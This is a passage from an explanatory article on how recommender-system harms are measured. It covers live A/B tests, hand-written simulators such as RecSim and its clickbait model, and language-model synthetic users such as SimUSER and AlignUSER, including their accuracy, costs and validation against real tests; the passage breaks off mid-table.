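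Some harms leave no clear trace in behavior, so the platform has to survey people to measure them. Surveys need fewer participants than one might expect. If ratings of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 (an invented figure), detecting a one-point shift takes 16 × 25² / 1² = 10,000 answers per arm, or 500,000 invitations per arm at a response rate of 2%. The comparison is fair only if the new version doesn't change who answers. If it drives away the people it annoys most, the survey will miss them and the version will look better than it is. Surveys are also less useful for detecting manipulation, since people may not notice that a recommender has changed their tastes.

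An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform shows how much the choice of metric matters. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender gave these videos a small ranking bonus for users in the treatment group, until one had appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

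Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. The campaign revealed that these users liked it, and the system began to show them more. The campaign succeeded on total engagement, the platform's main business metric, and looked like a failure only because it was meant to reduce late-night use. We can't tell from the usage data whether people spent the extra hours compulsively or were simply enjoying a better feed.

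### The people in the test group

The platform, which has over 400 million daily users, assigned 10% of its registered users to the sleep campaign. Ending the campaign removed the ranking bonus but not what the recommender had learned, so the effect outlasted the test. Rolling back a harmful ranking change may likewise leave some of the harm in place.

New YouTube Music users go through a setup process in which they pick artists they like. Hsu and colleagues point out that people do this only once, and that a bad experimental version may lose them for good.

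The main defense of live tests is that launching a change without one is usually worse. In the rare-harm example, about 320 more people are harmed during the test, compared with 50,000 after a launch to a billion users. A platform that launches an untested change is also experimenting on its users, but has no comparison group to learn from. This is a strong argument for testing changes that the platform would otherwise launch. It is weaker when staff already suspect that a version is harmful, or are testing it mainly out of curiosity, because the platform could then leave the feed alone.

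The defense also leaves unanswered the objection that users rarely know they are in a particular test. Asking for consent would make the experiment fairer to them but harder to interpret, since people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people who know a test is about their sleep may go to bed earlier. A check that rejected the worst versions before the live test would expose fewer people to them without requiring anyone's consent, but only if it could identify those versions.

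## Simulators with hand-written user models: RecSim and others

Before language models could simulate users, researchers had to write user models by hand, specifying what a simulated person likes, how that person picks from a list, and how each item changes their later behavior. Google's RecSim is an open-source toolkit for building such simulations. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to help researchers develop recommenders that plan for the long term, a task for which logged data are poorly suited.

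### The parts of RecSim

A RecSim simulation has four parts, and researchers can change any of them separately:

- The item model creates items with features such as topic, length and quality.
- The user model creates users. The recommender can see some of their features, such as age group, but others, such as interests and satisfaction, are hidden from it.
- The choice model determines which item a user picks from a list.
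- The transition model determines how that item changes the user, for instance by increasing interest in its topic or using up free time.

Researchers plug in the recommender they want to test. In each round, the simulator gives it some candidate items and the user's visible features, and the recommender returns a list. The choice model then produces a response, such as a click and a watch time. This response can also depend on the user's hidden features. The transition model then updates the user, and the recommender can learn from the response before the next round.

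A common choice model is the multinomial logit:

probability of picking item i = e^(score of i) / sum over all items j in the list of e^(score of j)

If a list has two items with scores of 1 and 0, the user picks the first with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%.

Researchers can use RecSim to test how much a result depends on an assumption about users. Ie and colleagues compared two recommenders on users with fixed, hidden interests. One always picked what would suit the average user, while the other also tried topics it had little data on. When interest in a topic mattered much more to users than an item's quality, trying unfamiliar topics raised the click rate from 17.6% to 25.2%. When interest mattered less, the rates were almost the same, at 9.6% and 9.8%.

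### A user who tires of clickbait

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, describe a simulated user for whom clickbait is engaging now but reduces satisfaction later. They call clickbait "chocolate" and quality items "kale". Three formulas define the user:

new exposure = β × old exposure + 1 after a quality item, or − 1 after clickbait

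satisfaction = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ × exposure))

engagement = a random draw from a normal distribution with mean satisfaction × μ and standard deviation σ

Exposure is a running total of quality items minus clickbait. In the paper's first experiment, β is 0.9, so the influence of each past item fades by 10% with every new one, and exposure stays between −10 and 10. The sensitivity τ, which controls how strongly exposure affects satisfaction, is 0.25. The engagement level μ is 8 for clickbait and 2 for quality items, and σ is 0.5.

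Suppose a user starts with an exposure of 0, which gives a satisfaction of 0.5. The first clickbait item produces an average engagement of 0.5 × 8 = 4. Exposure then falls to 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and satisfaction to 1 / (1 + e^0.25) = 0.44, so the second clickbait item produces only 3.5. The table continues this calculation, without the random noise, for a recommender that shows only clickbait and for one that shows only quality items.

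| Item | Exposure, clickbait | Satisfaction, clickbait | Engagement, clickbait | Exposure, quality | Satisfaction, quality | Engagement, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 3 | −1.90 | 0.38 | 3.07 | 1.90 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 4 | −2.71 | 0.34 | 2.69 | 2.71 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| 9 | −5.70 | 0.19 | 1.55 | 5.70 | 0.81 | 1.61 |
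| Long run | −10 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.85 |

From the ninth item on, quality items produce more engagement than clickbait, but clickbait's early lead keeps its total higher until the 24th item. An A/B test that ended after eight items per user would show that clickbait doubled engagement, with a total of 21.4 against 10.7.

Showing only quality items doesn't maximize engagement either. Repeating a cycle of one clickbait item and two quality items eventually yields engagement of about 2.86 per item, compared with 1.85 from quality items alone, but satisfaction settles at around 0.70 instead of 0.92. Mladenov and colleagues also find that the best strategy for long-term engagement is to show quality items when satisfaction is low and clickbait when it is high. So a recommender designed to maximize engagement would keep users less satisfied than they could be, even if it planned far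 ahead.

A recommender that learns by trial and error may not find that strategy. At the start, one clickbait item lowers the average engagement with a following quality item by only 0.12, a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise. When Mladenov and colleagues gave a learning recommender imprecise readings of satisfaction, it often learned poor strategies. Making it repeat each choice several times in a row let the effects add up and, in the best case, nearly doubled its results.

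The model has some empirical basis, since its slow changes in satisfaction resemble the curves from Google's study of ads blindness and from a YouTube experiment with more varied recommendations. But Mladenov and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to data. An item also doesn't correspond to any particular length of time, so 24 items could mean an afternoon or a month.

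### Fitting users to data with RecSim NG

The original RecSim can only generate behavior from parameters that researchers set. Its successor, RecSim NG, can also estimate parameters from recorded behavior. It can calculate how probable a log would be under given parameters, then adjust them to make the log as probable as possible (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021).

In an invented example, a user starts with an exposure of 0, sees five clickbait items in a row, and has an engagement of 2.5 with the fifth. The model above predicts an average engagement of 2.38 with that item if τ is 0.25, and 1.22 if τ is 0.5. If σ is 0.5, the observation is about 26 times as likely with a τ of 0.25 as with a τ of 0.5. A real fit would combine many such observations.

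Real logs don't record satisfaction, which makes user models harder to fit. RecSim NG can sample many possible histories of a hidden feature, favoring those that best explain the recorded choices, and use them to estimate the model's parameters. In one demonstration, simulated users grow more satisfied when recommendations improve from one list to the next and less satisfied when recommendations get worse. If their satisfaction drops far enough, they effectively leave the platform. RecSim NG fitted this model to generated data that left out the hidden features.

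RecSim NG also lets users and content providers affect one another, whereas the original simulates one user at a time and assumes that users don't influence each other. It can run large populations in parallel on specialized chips. Google Research's *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* says that simulations on this scale are needed to assess a recommender's long-term effects on satisfaction, fairness and safety.

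As with other models trained on logs, the fit is reliable only for sequences of items that the old recommender showed reasonably often.

### Choosing artists for new YouTube Music users

Google has tested a fitted simulator against live results. Hsu and colleagues used RecSim NG to simulate YouTube Music's setup process for new users. As people scroll through artists and select some, the recommender chooses which to show next. Google wanted to compare ways of choosing without testing each one live.

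New users have no listening history, so their tastes are unknown when they sign up. The researchers therefore looked at people who had gone through an earlier version of the setup and then used the app for some weeks. They estimated each person's tastes at sign-up from the artists that person listened to most in those weeks.

Hsu and colleagues trained two neural networks on these data. The first creates a population of simulated users, each with a location, a device type and a list of favorite artists. The second simulates the session by predicting, for each artist, whether the user will select or skip it and whether they will then continue or stop.

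The simulated users interacted with YouTube Music's production software through test accounts. A separate service stored their data, so their selections couldn't affect recommendations for real people.

The first test evaluated a new version that favored artists the user was likely to select. The simulated users were trained only on data collected under the previous version. The table shows changes relative to the previous version, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

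| | Live test (134,000 users) | Simulation (200,000 users) | After launch (500,000 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists selected | −0.76% [−5.05 to 3.04] | +1.36% [−0.11 to 2.83] | +1.17% [−0.03 to 2.36] |
| Artists shown | −1.25% [−3.57 to 1.07] | −1.02% [−1.74 to −0.31] | −0.78% [−1.15 to −0.41] |

The simulation's estimates were closer to the post-launch results than the live test's were. This is encouraging, but the live test's wide intervals also include the post-launch results, so the two methods don't conflict. The post-launch results come from a before-and-after comparison, so they could also reflect other changes over time.

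The simulation's narrower intervals are less of an advantage than they seem because they reflect the randomness of simulating a limited number of users but not the possibility that the users are unrealistic. Simulating 100 times as many users would make the intervals a tenth as wide, even if they behaved nothing like real people. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for separate estimates of the uncertainty in the model itself.

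They then used the simulator to choose among three new versions. The best one increased click rate by 1.15% in simulation, with an interval that included zero. In a live test, the increase was 2.06%, with an interval from 0.20% to 3.92%, and Google launched that version.

Finally, the researchers simulated nine settings for how heavily to weight artist variety, and compared three of them in a large live test.

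| Weight on variety | Change in selections, simulated | Change in selections, live |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% | −0.12% |
| 0.05 | +0.84% | +0.75% |
| 0.2 | +2.35% | +0.79% |

The simulation ranked the three settings in the same order as the live test, but a random ranking would do so one time in six. The true order is also uncertain, because the live results had margins of error between 1.2 and 2 percentage points. When the researchers split the live test into three shorter periods, each period gave a different order, and only one matched the full test. The simulation did worse at predicting the number of artists shown. It predicted the largest increase for the setting of 0.001, but the number fell slightly under that setting in the live test.

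The study is good evidence that a fitted simulator can help choose which versions to test live, at least when they are similar to versions people have already used. Hsu and colleagues attribute their success partly to this similarity and to varied training data. They also warn that if a simulator underestimates a good version, the platform will discard it and won't notice the mistake unless it tests some of the rejected versions anyway.

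The study provides little evidence about harms that develop slowly. The researchers predicted selections within a single setup session and had plentiful data on the same behavior to check their predictions against. A simulator of polarization or compulsive use would need similar data on those outcomes, collected over months.

### Simulators for other purposes

RecoGym simulates people who browse an online shop on their own and sometimes see recommendations or ads. According to Ie and colleagues, researchers can configure how users respond, but recommendations can't change the users' state. RecoGym is therefore useful for testing how well a recommender learns which ads people click, but it can't represent someone who gradually tires of ads.

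*KuaiSim* describes a simulator from Kuaishou Tech, the company behind the Kuaishou video app. It covers users' immediate responses to a list, their behavior over a whole session, and whether they return for another. Its developers tested it on a dataset of Kuaishou users' behavior and on film ratings from MovieLens. Return visits matter for studying compulsive use because a recommender could make people open the app more often without lengthening any single session.

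With WW, Facebook put more effort into making the platform realistic. *WES* (2020) describes bots that act on Facebook's real back-end code, isolated from real users. When one bot sends another a friend request, the request passes through the same software as a real one. Facebook uses WW to look for improvements in reliability, integrity and privacy, and Hsu and colleagues mention simulated scams and spam attacks as examples. Running on real code can reveal platform flaws that a simplified copy would miss, but it doesn't make the bots behave more like people.

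Researchers who study whole populations often prefer agent-based models, in which many different individuals follow simple rules and overall patterns emerge from their interactions. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2021) argues that these models are better suited to studying such emergent patterns than RecSim or RecoGym, which are mainly for training and comparing recommenders. *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022) uses an agent-based model to study the effects over time of different strategies for balancing users' interests with the company's.

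### How feedback loops make users more alike

Simulations are particularly useful for studying feedback loops, because researchers know the simulated users' true preferences. On a live platform, it is hard to tell whether people play a song because they like it or because the recommender keeps suggesting it.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) examines feedback loops in a range of simulated recommenders. The feedback made users behave more alike without making them correspondingly better off. It also increased the recommender's influence on which items users consumed.

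An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 listeners, 52 prefer song A and 48 prefer song B, and at first everyone plays their favorite. The recommender then puts song A, the more popular song, at the top for everyone. If 70% of each group play whatever is at the top and the rest look for their favorite, song A gets about 86 plays. The chance that two randomly chosen listeners play the same song rises from 50% to about 76%. Nobody's taste has changed, but about 34 people now play a song they like less. When the platform retrains its recommender, song A will look far more popular than song B in the new data.

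This effect depends on people often accepting the top recommendation and on the recommender not distinguishing between the two groups. A well-personalized recommender could give each group its favorite. So the simulations provide evidence that a feedback loop can make people more alike under plausible conditions, but not that it has done so on any particular platform. People could also become more alike within each political party while the parties drift apart, so more similar behavior doesn't necessarily mean less polarization.

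### Harms appear only if someone includes their cause

A common criticism of these simulators is that their users are too simple. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls the user models in RecSim, RecSim NG, RecoGym and similar toolkits "overly simplistic". *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that realistic distributions of users and items for RecSim are hard to choose without enough data.

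Ie and colleagues say they want RecSim's simulations to capture particular aspects of user behavior well enough to compare recommenders under controlled conditions. More realism would help with forecasts, but that wasn't their goal. They say they weren't trying to build a perfect simulator and don't expect anyone to deploy a recommender trained in one. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) similarly questions whether studying a recommender's effects requires very realistic users. On this view, a simulation shows how a recommender would affect people if they responded in the way the model assumes.

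The clickbait model shows why such answers can be useful. Under its assumption that clickbait lowers satisfaction, a short A/B test can favor the wrong version, and a recommender that maximizes long-term engagement will still use some clickbait. Neither result is obvious from the formulas. The model can't provide evidence for the assumption itself.

It also shows which facts about real people would matter. With the other parameters unchanged, quality items can overtake clickbait only if satisfaction under the quality policy rises above 0.8, the level at which both produce an engagement of 1.6. Since exposure can't exceed 10, this requires a sensitivity, τ, of at least 0.14. If people are less sensitive than that, clickbait will produce more engagement no matter how long the test lasts. A platform could try to estimate this sensitivity with a long experiment like Google's study of ads.

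Another advantage of hand-written models is that other researchers can check them. RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial based on the clickbait model, describes users who are more likely to click on clickbait, which lowers their satisfaction. However, its code reverses the quality scale when calculating satisfaction and engagement but not clicks. As a result, the simulated users are more likely to click on items that make them more satisfied, the opposite of the intended scenario. A careful reader can find this mistake by comparing the formulas with the code. The neural networks in the YouTube Music study are harder to check this way.

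The main weakness is that a simulator can't show a harm's effects until someone has thought of its cause. If τ is zero in the clickbait model, satisfaction never changes and clickbait looks harmless. A simulation can show compulsive use if its users have trouble weighing immediate rewards against their long-term well-being, which *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) identifies as one source of social media overuse. It can show manipulation only if recommendations can change what its users want. If a simulator lacks these mechanisms, finding no harm in it is not evidence that the recommender is safe.

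Facebook's 2018 reweighting would have been hard to test in these simulators. RecSim NG can represent content providers who respond to the ranking, so a simulation could have included a political party that posts whatever gets the most comments. But Facebook's staff would have had to suspect in 2017 that parties would react this way. They would also have had to give each post a numerical feature for anger, because in these simulators an item is usually a set of numbers, such as its topic and quality. Simulators with language-model users can present items as text. The one in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), for example, shows its users pages of titles and descriptions, so nobody has to decide in advance which features of an item will matter.

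## How a language model plays a user of a recommender

A language model only produces text and can't browse a feed by itself, so researchers write a program that lets it act as a synthetic user. The program gives the model a written description of a person and a page of items, and prompts it to predict what that person would do next. The program then carries out the predicted action and describes the result in the next prompt. The model's predictions replace the equations in a hand-written simulator.

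### One session, step by step

SimUSER, which Bougie and Watanabe built at the Toyota subsidiary Woven by Toyota, has most of the usual parts. Suppose a film site has 120 ratings from one woman and knows nothing else about her. (She and her numbers are invented, but the steps are SimUSER's.)

The program first infers a persona. It draws 50 of her films at random and has the model summarize her taste, for instance that she likes slow thrillers and dislikes musicals. The model then writes five candidate personas, each with an age, an occupation, and scores from 1 to 3 on five personality traits. To choose one, the program asks the model to rate samples of the woman's history, and samples of other people's, from each candidate's point of view:

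persona score = total for her samples − total for other people's samples

Suppose a simulated 45-year-old nurse gives the user's samples 12 points and the others 7, while a simulated 20-year-old student gives them 11 and 9. The method picks the nurse, because her margin is 5 points and the student's is 2. The real user may be neither a nurse nor a student. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on film raters who had stated their age and occupation. The method identified the correct age for 72% of them and the correct occupation for 67%.

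The simulated user's description also includes how picky she is, based on her average rating. She is "extremely picky" if it is below 3.5 out of 5 and "not picky" if it is 4.5 or above. Without such an instruction, language models playing users tend to like too many of the items they are shown.

Next, the program fills her memory. Each past rating becomes a sentence, such as "I liked The Sixth Sense based on my review score of 5". A second memory links films to the people who liked them and to facts such as their actors. It measures how closely two films are related by counting the paths between them:

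similarity = 2 × paths between the films / (paths from the first to itself + paths from the second to itself)

If one film has five listed actors, the other has three, and they share two, their similarity through actors is 2 × 2 / (5 + 3) = 0.5.

The recommender now returns a page of four films, which the program writes out as text. The woman would see posters, so SimUSER converts them to captions beforehand. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, writes each caption, and a second model checks the caption's factual claims. The corrected caption goes into the prompt.

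For each film, the model decides whether the simulated user would watch or skip it, starting from five retrieved memories and three related films. It then checks for contradictions, such as choosing a horror film for someone who hates horror, and can retrieve more memories and change its answer. It rates each chosen film from 1 to 5 and describes the user's feelings about it. No one actually watches the film, so the model bases the rating on the film's description, the memories, and anything it learned about the film in training.

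Finally, the model estimates her satisfaction, fatigue and emotion, and picks an action: open a film's details, turn the page, or leave. It estimates fatigue without a formula. To prevent hasty exits, SimUSER makes the model answer questions such as "What would happen if you exited now?" and reconsider its choice. The program saves new memories of what she saw, chose and rated, and carries out the action. If she leaves, it asks her to rate her satisfaction from 1 to 10 and explain the rating.

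### Posters, fatigue and daily schedules

RecAgent and Agent4Rec, both from 2023, came before SimUSER. RecAgent let synthetic users interact with one another as well as with a recommender. Agent4Rec had synthetic users go through film recommendations page by page. SimUSER borrows Agent4Rec's measures of how active people are, how closely they follow average opinion, and how varied their tastes are. In Bougie and Watanabe's tests, Agent4Rec's users tended to leave early and to give similar films very different ratings.

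Neither of the 2023 systems used images. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model film posters. Its system, A/B Agent, has a home page with posters, titles, ratings and genres, and a details page for each film with its plot and cast. It can also retrieve memories of films with similar posters. The model sees the posters but not screenshots of the whole page, so the simulation leaves out most of the layout.

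A/B Agent also replaces the model's estimate of fatigue with a budget. Each action uses up some of it, and the user leaves when it is gone:

cost = base cost × (M − (interest − 1) / 4 × (M − m))

Interest is the model's 1-to-5 rating of the current page, and M and m are the largest and smallest multipliers. The base cost depends on the action and on which language model is playing the user.

| Action | Base cost, GPT-4o | Base cost, GPT-4o-mini |
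|---|---|---|
| Next or previous page | 2 | 2 |
| Return from the details page | 2 | 5 |
| Open a film's details | 15 | 2 |
| Watch and rate a film | 40 | 10 |

Suppose the budget is 30, GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5 (invented values). Watching a film then uses 5 units of the budget at the highest interest and 15 at the lowest. If browsing used none, an enthusiastic user could watch six films and a bored one only two.

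The penalties for simulated users' actions don't measure human tiredness. The penalty for opening a film's details is 7.5 times as large with GPT-4o as with GPT-4o-mini, presumably because the two models would otherwise click at very different rates. Even with this adjustment, the click rate for the best film recommender was 45% with GPT-4o and 29% with GPT-4o-mini. The order of the five recommenders by click rate was the same with both models and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues compare that order with scores they label "Real-World", but those scores are Recall and nDCG on held-out data, not results from live users.

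ContextSim, the system in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, gives the simulated user a reason to open the app. A language model writes a schedule for each user's day in 30-minute slots, with activities and places that depend on the persona, the weather, the season and whether it is a weekend. In each slot, the program checks whether the user would look for recommendations. If so, the prompt includes the time, place, mood, energy, goal and budget. A quicker version simulates 30 days in advance and adds a summary of those days to the persona.

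The schedules mainly make the timing of simulated activity more realistic. Among real film raters, 35% of activity fell between 6 p.m. and midnight, compared with 37% for ContextSim and 25% for SimUSER, which spreads activity evenly over the day. Removing the schedules raised the typical error in predicted ratings only from 0.45 to 0.49 points on the five-point scale.

*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint mostly by researchers at Meta, proposes a simulated user who can talk to the recommender. For each item, the language model reasons about it, chooses an action, and updates a description of the user's state of mind. The actions resemble those on a social feed: click, comment, share, like, watch for some number of seconds, skip, or leave. Before leaving, the user can tell the recommender what was wrong, for example by asking for fewer hairstyling videos, and a recommender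 that understands such requests can try again.

RecoWorld is meant for training recommenders as well as testing them. It rewards retention, meaning long sessions with short gaps between them. A recommender could earn that reward by getting people to use it compulsively, so testing for this harm would require a separate measure. Liu and colleagues describe how they would compare simulated sessions with those of human annotators, but they present no experimental results.

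Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, bring back equations. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the user's state: mental energy, emotional satisfaction, and how well the items fit the user's self-image. After each item, the program updates them with rules such as

new energy = old energy + 0.35 × (attraction − fatigue)

new satisfaction = old satisfaction + 0.35 × (target − old satisfaction)

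Fatigue rises when items are demanding or too much like earlier ones, and the target depends on how well the current item suits the user. In an example with invented values, a user's energy drops from 0.60 to 0.53 after they see an item with an attraction of 0.3 and a fatigue of 0.5. The rules work much like the running total in the clickbait model. Zhang and colleagues say that their three numbers are not validated psychological measures.

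A small trained model then chooses a click or a skip from this state. The program calls a large language model only when the small one has low confidence or can't handle the action. If the large model also fails, the program chooses at random. In a test with one fixed recommender, 500 people clicked 30.0% of the time and 500 simulated users 29.6%. The simulated rate fell to 27.8% without memory and to 25.0% without memory or a user profile. Matching individual choices is much harder than matching an average. In a separate replay of film data, PsyBer-Agent chose the recorded action only 27.5% of the time, though this was the best result among five simulators.

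### Prompting and training

Researchers can get a language model to act like a particular person in two ways. They can prompt it, as SimUSER does, by putting everything about the person into its instructions and leaving the model unchanged. They can also train the model on records of what people did, so that it becomes more likely to make the choices people make.

AlignUSER trains Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, with two losses. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The first teaches the model what each action leads to:

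page loss = − sum of log p(next page | current page, action)

An example adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives the page that came next a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gives that page a probability of 0.1. By reducing this loss, the model learns, for example, that clicking on a product opens its details and that an empty search finds nothing.

The second loss teaches the model to choose as people do. Suppose a shopper put a laptop case in the cart. The model proposes three other actions that it considers plausible, such as reading the reviews, searching again, or leaving. The program finds out which page each would have led to, and the model explains why the shopper's choice was better and suited the persona. Training then makes the explanation and the human action more probable:

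explanation loss = − sum of log p(explanation, human action | current page, persona)

total loss = 1.0 × page loss + 0.5 × explanation loss

The model is given the shopper's action when it writes these explanations, so they may be plausible without being the shopper's actual reasons. They still improved predictions when Bougie and colleagues tested the model on OPeRA, a dataset of real online shopping sessions that also includes survey answers about the shoppers. With the page loss alone, the model correctly predicted 37.3% of next actions. Adding explanations for one alternative per step raised this to 44.5%. Three alternatives raised it to 51.5%, and five only to 52.1%.

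A prediction counts as correct only if it exactly matches what the user did, with the same product or button clicked, or the same words typed into the same box. The last column below shows scores from 0 to 100 for predicting how the session ended, such as with a purchase.

| Synthetic user | Method | Next action exactly right | Score for session outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Prompting | 8.3% | 37 |
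| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompting | 10.8% | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompting | 21.5% | 48 |
| SimUSER | Prompting, with memory | 24.2% | 60 |
| ContextSim | Training on explanations | 35.4% | 74 |
| AlignUSER | Training with both losses | 51.5% | 78 |
| AlignUSER+ | AlignUSER with SimUSER's graph memory and what-if questions | 52.9% | 81 |

Training on human behavior made a much bigger difference than adding memory and extra reasoning to a prompt. The persona helped surprisingly little. Removing it slightly raised the share of actions GPT-4.1 predicted correctly, to 22.1%, and raised its score for session outcomes from 48 to 58. The prompted models are no longer current, so newer ones may do better. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic, since a shopper who returned to the same page might choose differently.

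Even when 52.9% of simulated actions are right, simulated sessions soon diverge from real ones. If errors were independent, the chance of getting ten actions in a row right would be 0.529¹⁰, or about 1 in 600. Averages match more closely. AlignUSER's simulated users visited 5.1 pages per session, compared with 5.3 for people, and their purchase rate was off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for SimUSER.

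A simulation can estimate the effect of a ranking change correctly despite its errors, as long as those errors are the same under both versions. Suppose a change raises the share of shoppers who buy something from 10% to 12%. A simulation that predicts 20% and 22% gets the levels wrong but the treatment effect right, while one that predicts 10% under both versions matches the old data perfectly but misses the effect. Step-level accuracy doesn't distinguish these two simulations, so researchers also have to compare simulated effects with those from past A/B tests.

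### Scores for human-likeness

Many papers also report how human their synthetic users seem. Bougie and colleagues gave GPT-4o the record of a session and asked it to rate the user from 1 (most like an AI) to 5 (most like a human). On the OPeRA data, SimUSER scored 4.05 and AlignUSER 4.31. Despite these similar scores, SimUSER predicted fewer than a quarter of the shoppers' actions, while AlignUSER predicted more than half.

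A session can seem human without resembling the person it is supposed to simulate. If the persona likes comedies, a click on a comedy is believable, even if the real person skipped it. The judge may also give higher scores to good writing. Bougie and Watanabe noticed that sessions became more believable when the model described tiredness and feelings, which real click logs don't contain. The published scores cover only simulated users, so we can't tell whether 4.3 is close to what real sessions would get.

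In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, five people compared 200 pairs of simulated sessions, and their ranking of the systems broadly agreed with GPT-4o's. This suggests that GPT-4o judges sessions much as they do, but it doesn't show that the simulations are realistic, because the people didn't compare them with what real users did. Most of the paper's other tests use recorded behavior, such as ratings and purchases, which is better evidence.

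### What a large simulation costs

SimUSER needs several calls to a language model for each page. Bougie and colleagues report that 1,000 interactions cost $16 to $21 and take 10.1 hours if the program handles them one at a time. AlignUSER runs on the researchers' own hardware. It takes about 0.6 hours on four graphics processors and costs $6 to $8, not counting training.

A hypothetical comparison of two versions, with 1,000 users, 20 interactions per user on each version and five repeated runs, would require 200,000 interactions. The runs are repeated because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. At the prices above, SimUSER would cost $3,200 to $4,200 and take 84 days without parallel processing. AlignUSER would cost $1,200 to $1,600 and take five days.

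PsyBer-Agent has handled five million tasks, whereas most earlier systems simulated a few thousand users at most. But the tasks waited in a queue and went through at about four a second, so this was not a simulation of five million people sharing a platform. The run took 14 days and used 52 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. About 5% of the tasks failed.

To simulate a whole platform at a reasonable cost, researchers use cheaper substitutes for routine steps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, built a simulated video app that handles a request to the language model by making a live call, reusing a saved answer to a similar request, or applying a simple rule. As spending approaches the budget, the program shifts from live calls to saved answers and then to rules. Reusing answers may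 also reduce the variation between repeated runs.

The language model can write personas, video captions and plans for creators, and it can choose actions for selected users. But numerical rules decide how users watch. If a video's opening is too weak, the user swipes away. Otherwise the program compares two lists of 50 numbers, one for the user's interests and one for the video, and the match affects how long the user watches and whether they like, share or comment. By default, comments come from templates.

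In a 48-run experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared creators who followed a fixed posting plan with creators who could get plans from GPT-4. In the runs where GPT-4 was available, it cost an average of only $2.28 per run. Revenue from viewers' gifts was 3.6% higher in those runs, but the difference was only about half the typical variation between runs, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown the opposite.

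To save resources, this design handles viewers' reactions with rules, which brings back a weakness of hand-written simulators. An angry caption affects viewers only if the 50 numbers capture its anger. A platform worried about divisive posts would need language-model users at that step.

### What synthetic users share and what is missing

In SimUSER, A/B Agent and ContextSim, each simulated user browses alone. The users may share a catalog and a recommender, but they don't write posts for each other or argue in the comments. This setup is enough to test how people choose films, but not to study how the effects of a ranking change spread through a network.

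Users of the simulated video app can follow creators and post videos, and they all share the same video collection, view counts and trends. A new video goes to a test audience of about 100 users. If enough of them keep watching, it gets about 500 more impressions, and strong results after that can make it go viral. One user's decision to swipe away can therefore affect what strangers see. The app builds on OASIS, a simulator that supports up to a million synthetic users.

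A full feedback loop also requires retraining the recommender on the users' responses. Zhang and colleagues tried one round of this with A/B Agent, adding about 4,400 simulated clicks and viewings to roughly 700,000 real records. Eight recommenders became slightly better at predicting real responses when trained on the simulated viewings. This tested whether simulated data can improve a recommender, but not what happens to users after many rounds.

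Most designs leave out a person's life outside the recommender, including friends, news, and other apps. ContextSim's schedules supply some of this context, but a language model invents them, and its developers warn that the schedules may miss rare events and sudden changes in taste. Text descriptions also omit the look of a page and the sound and movement of a video, which may be what keeps someone watching.

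The largest omission is how users behave over long periods. Researchers have tested these systems mainly on films, books, games, shopping and food, where a session lasts a few dozen steps at most. Bougie and colleagues say that news and social media feeds may require longer memory and explicit long-term goals.

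## Do synthetic users predict the results of live tests?

The most direct way to check synthetic users is to rerun old A/B tests with them and compare the simulated effects with the live ones. For recommenders, the largest such comparison uses one company's private data, and how well the simulations did is unclear. Researchers have published more detail about tests of marketing and shop designs. In those tests, synthetic users often get the direction of an effect right, but sometimes hardly more often than a simple guess would, and they can greatly exaggerate the effect's size.

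### Fifty-five tests on a food platform

Researchers at Woven by Toyota have used the company's records of 55 A/B tests from a large food recommendation platform to check three simulators: SimUSER, AlignUSER and ContextSim. Each test compared several ways of recommending food, and the main outcome was the average number of pages people visited.

ContextSim created one simulated user for each real user in a test, using only information from before the test began. It ran the simulation with each version of the recommender and compared the simulated page counts with the real ones using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

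SimUSER had a higher correlation than the older simulators Agent4Rec and RecAgent, and AlignUSER and ContextSim later had higher correlations than SimUSER. The researchers report that these differences are statistically significant. However, all three papers show the correlations only in a figure, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the data are proprietary.

A high correlation also might not mean that the simulators predict treatment effects. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* describes correlating simulated and real page counts, but doesn't mention first subtracting one version's count from the other's. If the researchers used the counts themselves, a simulator could achieve a high correlation just by predicting which groups of users browse a lot. The invented example below shows how.

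| Test | Old version, real pages | New version, real pages | Old version, simulated pages | New version, simulated pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
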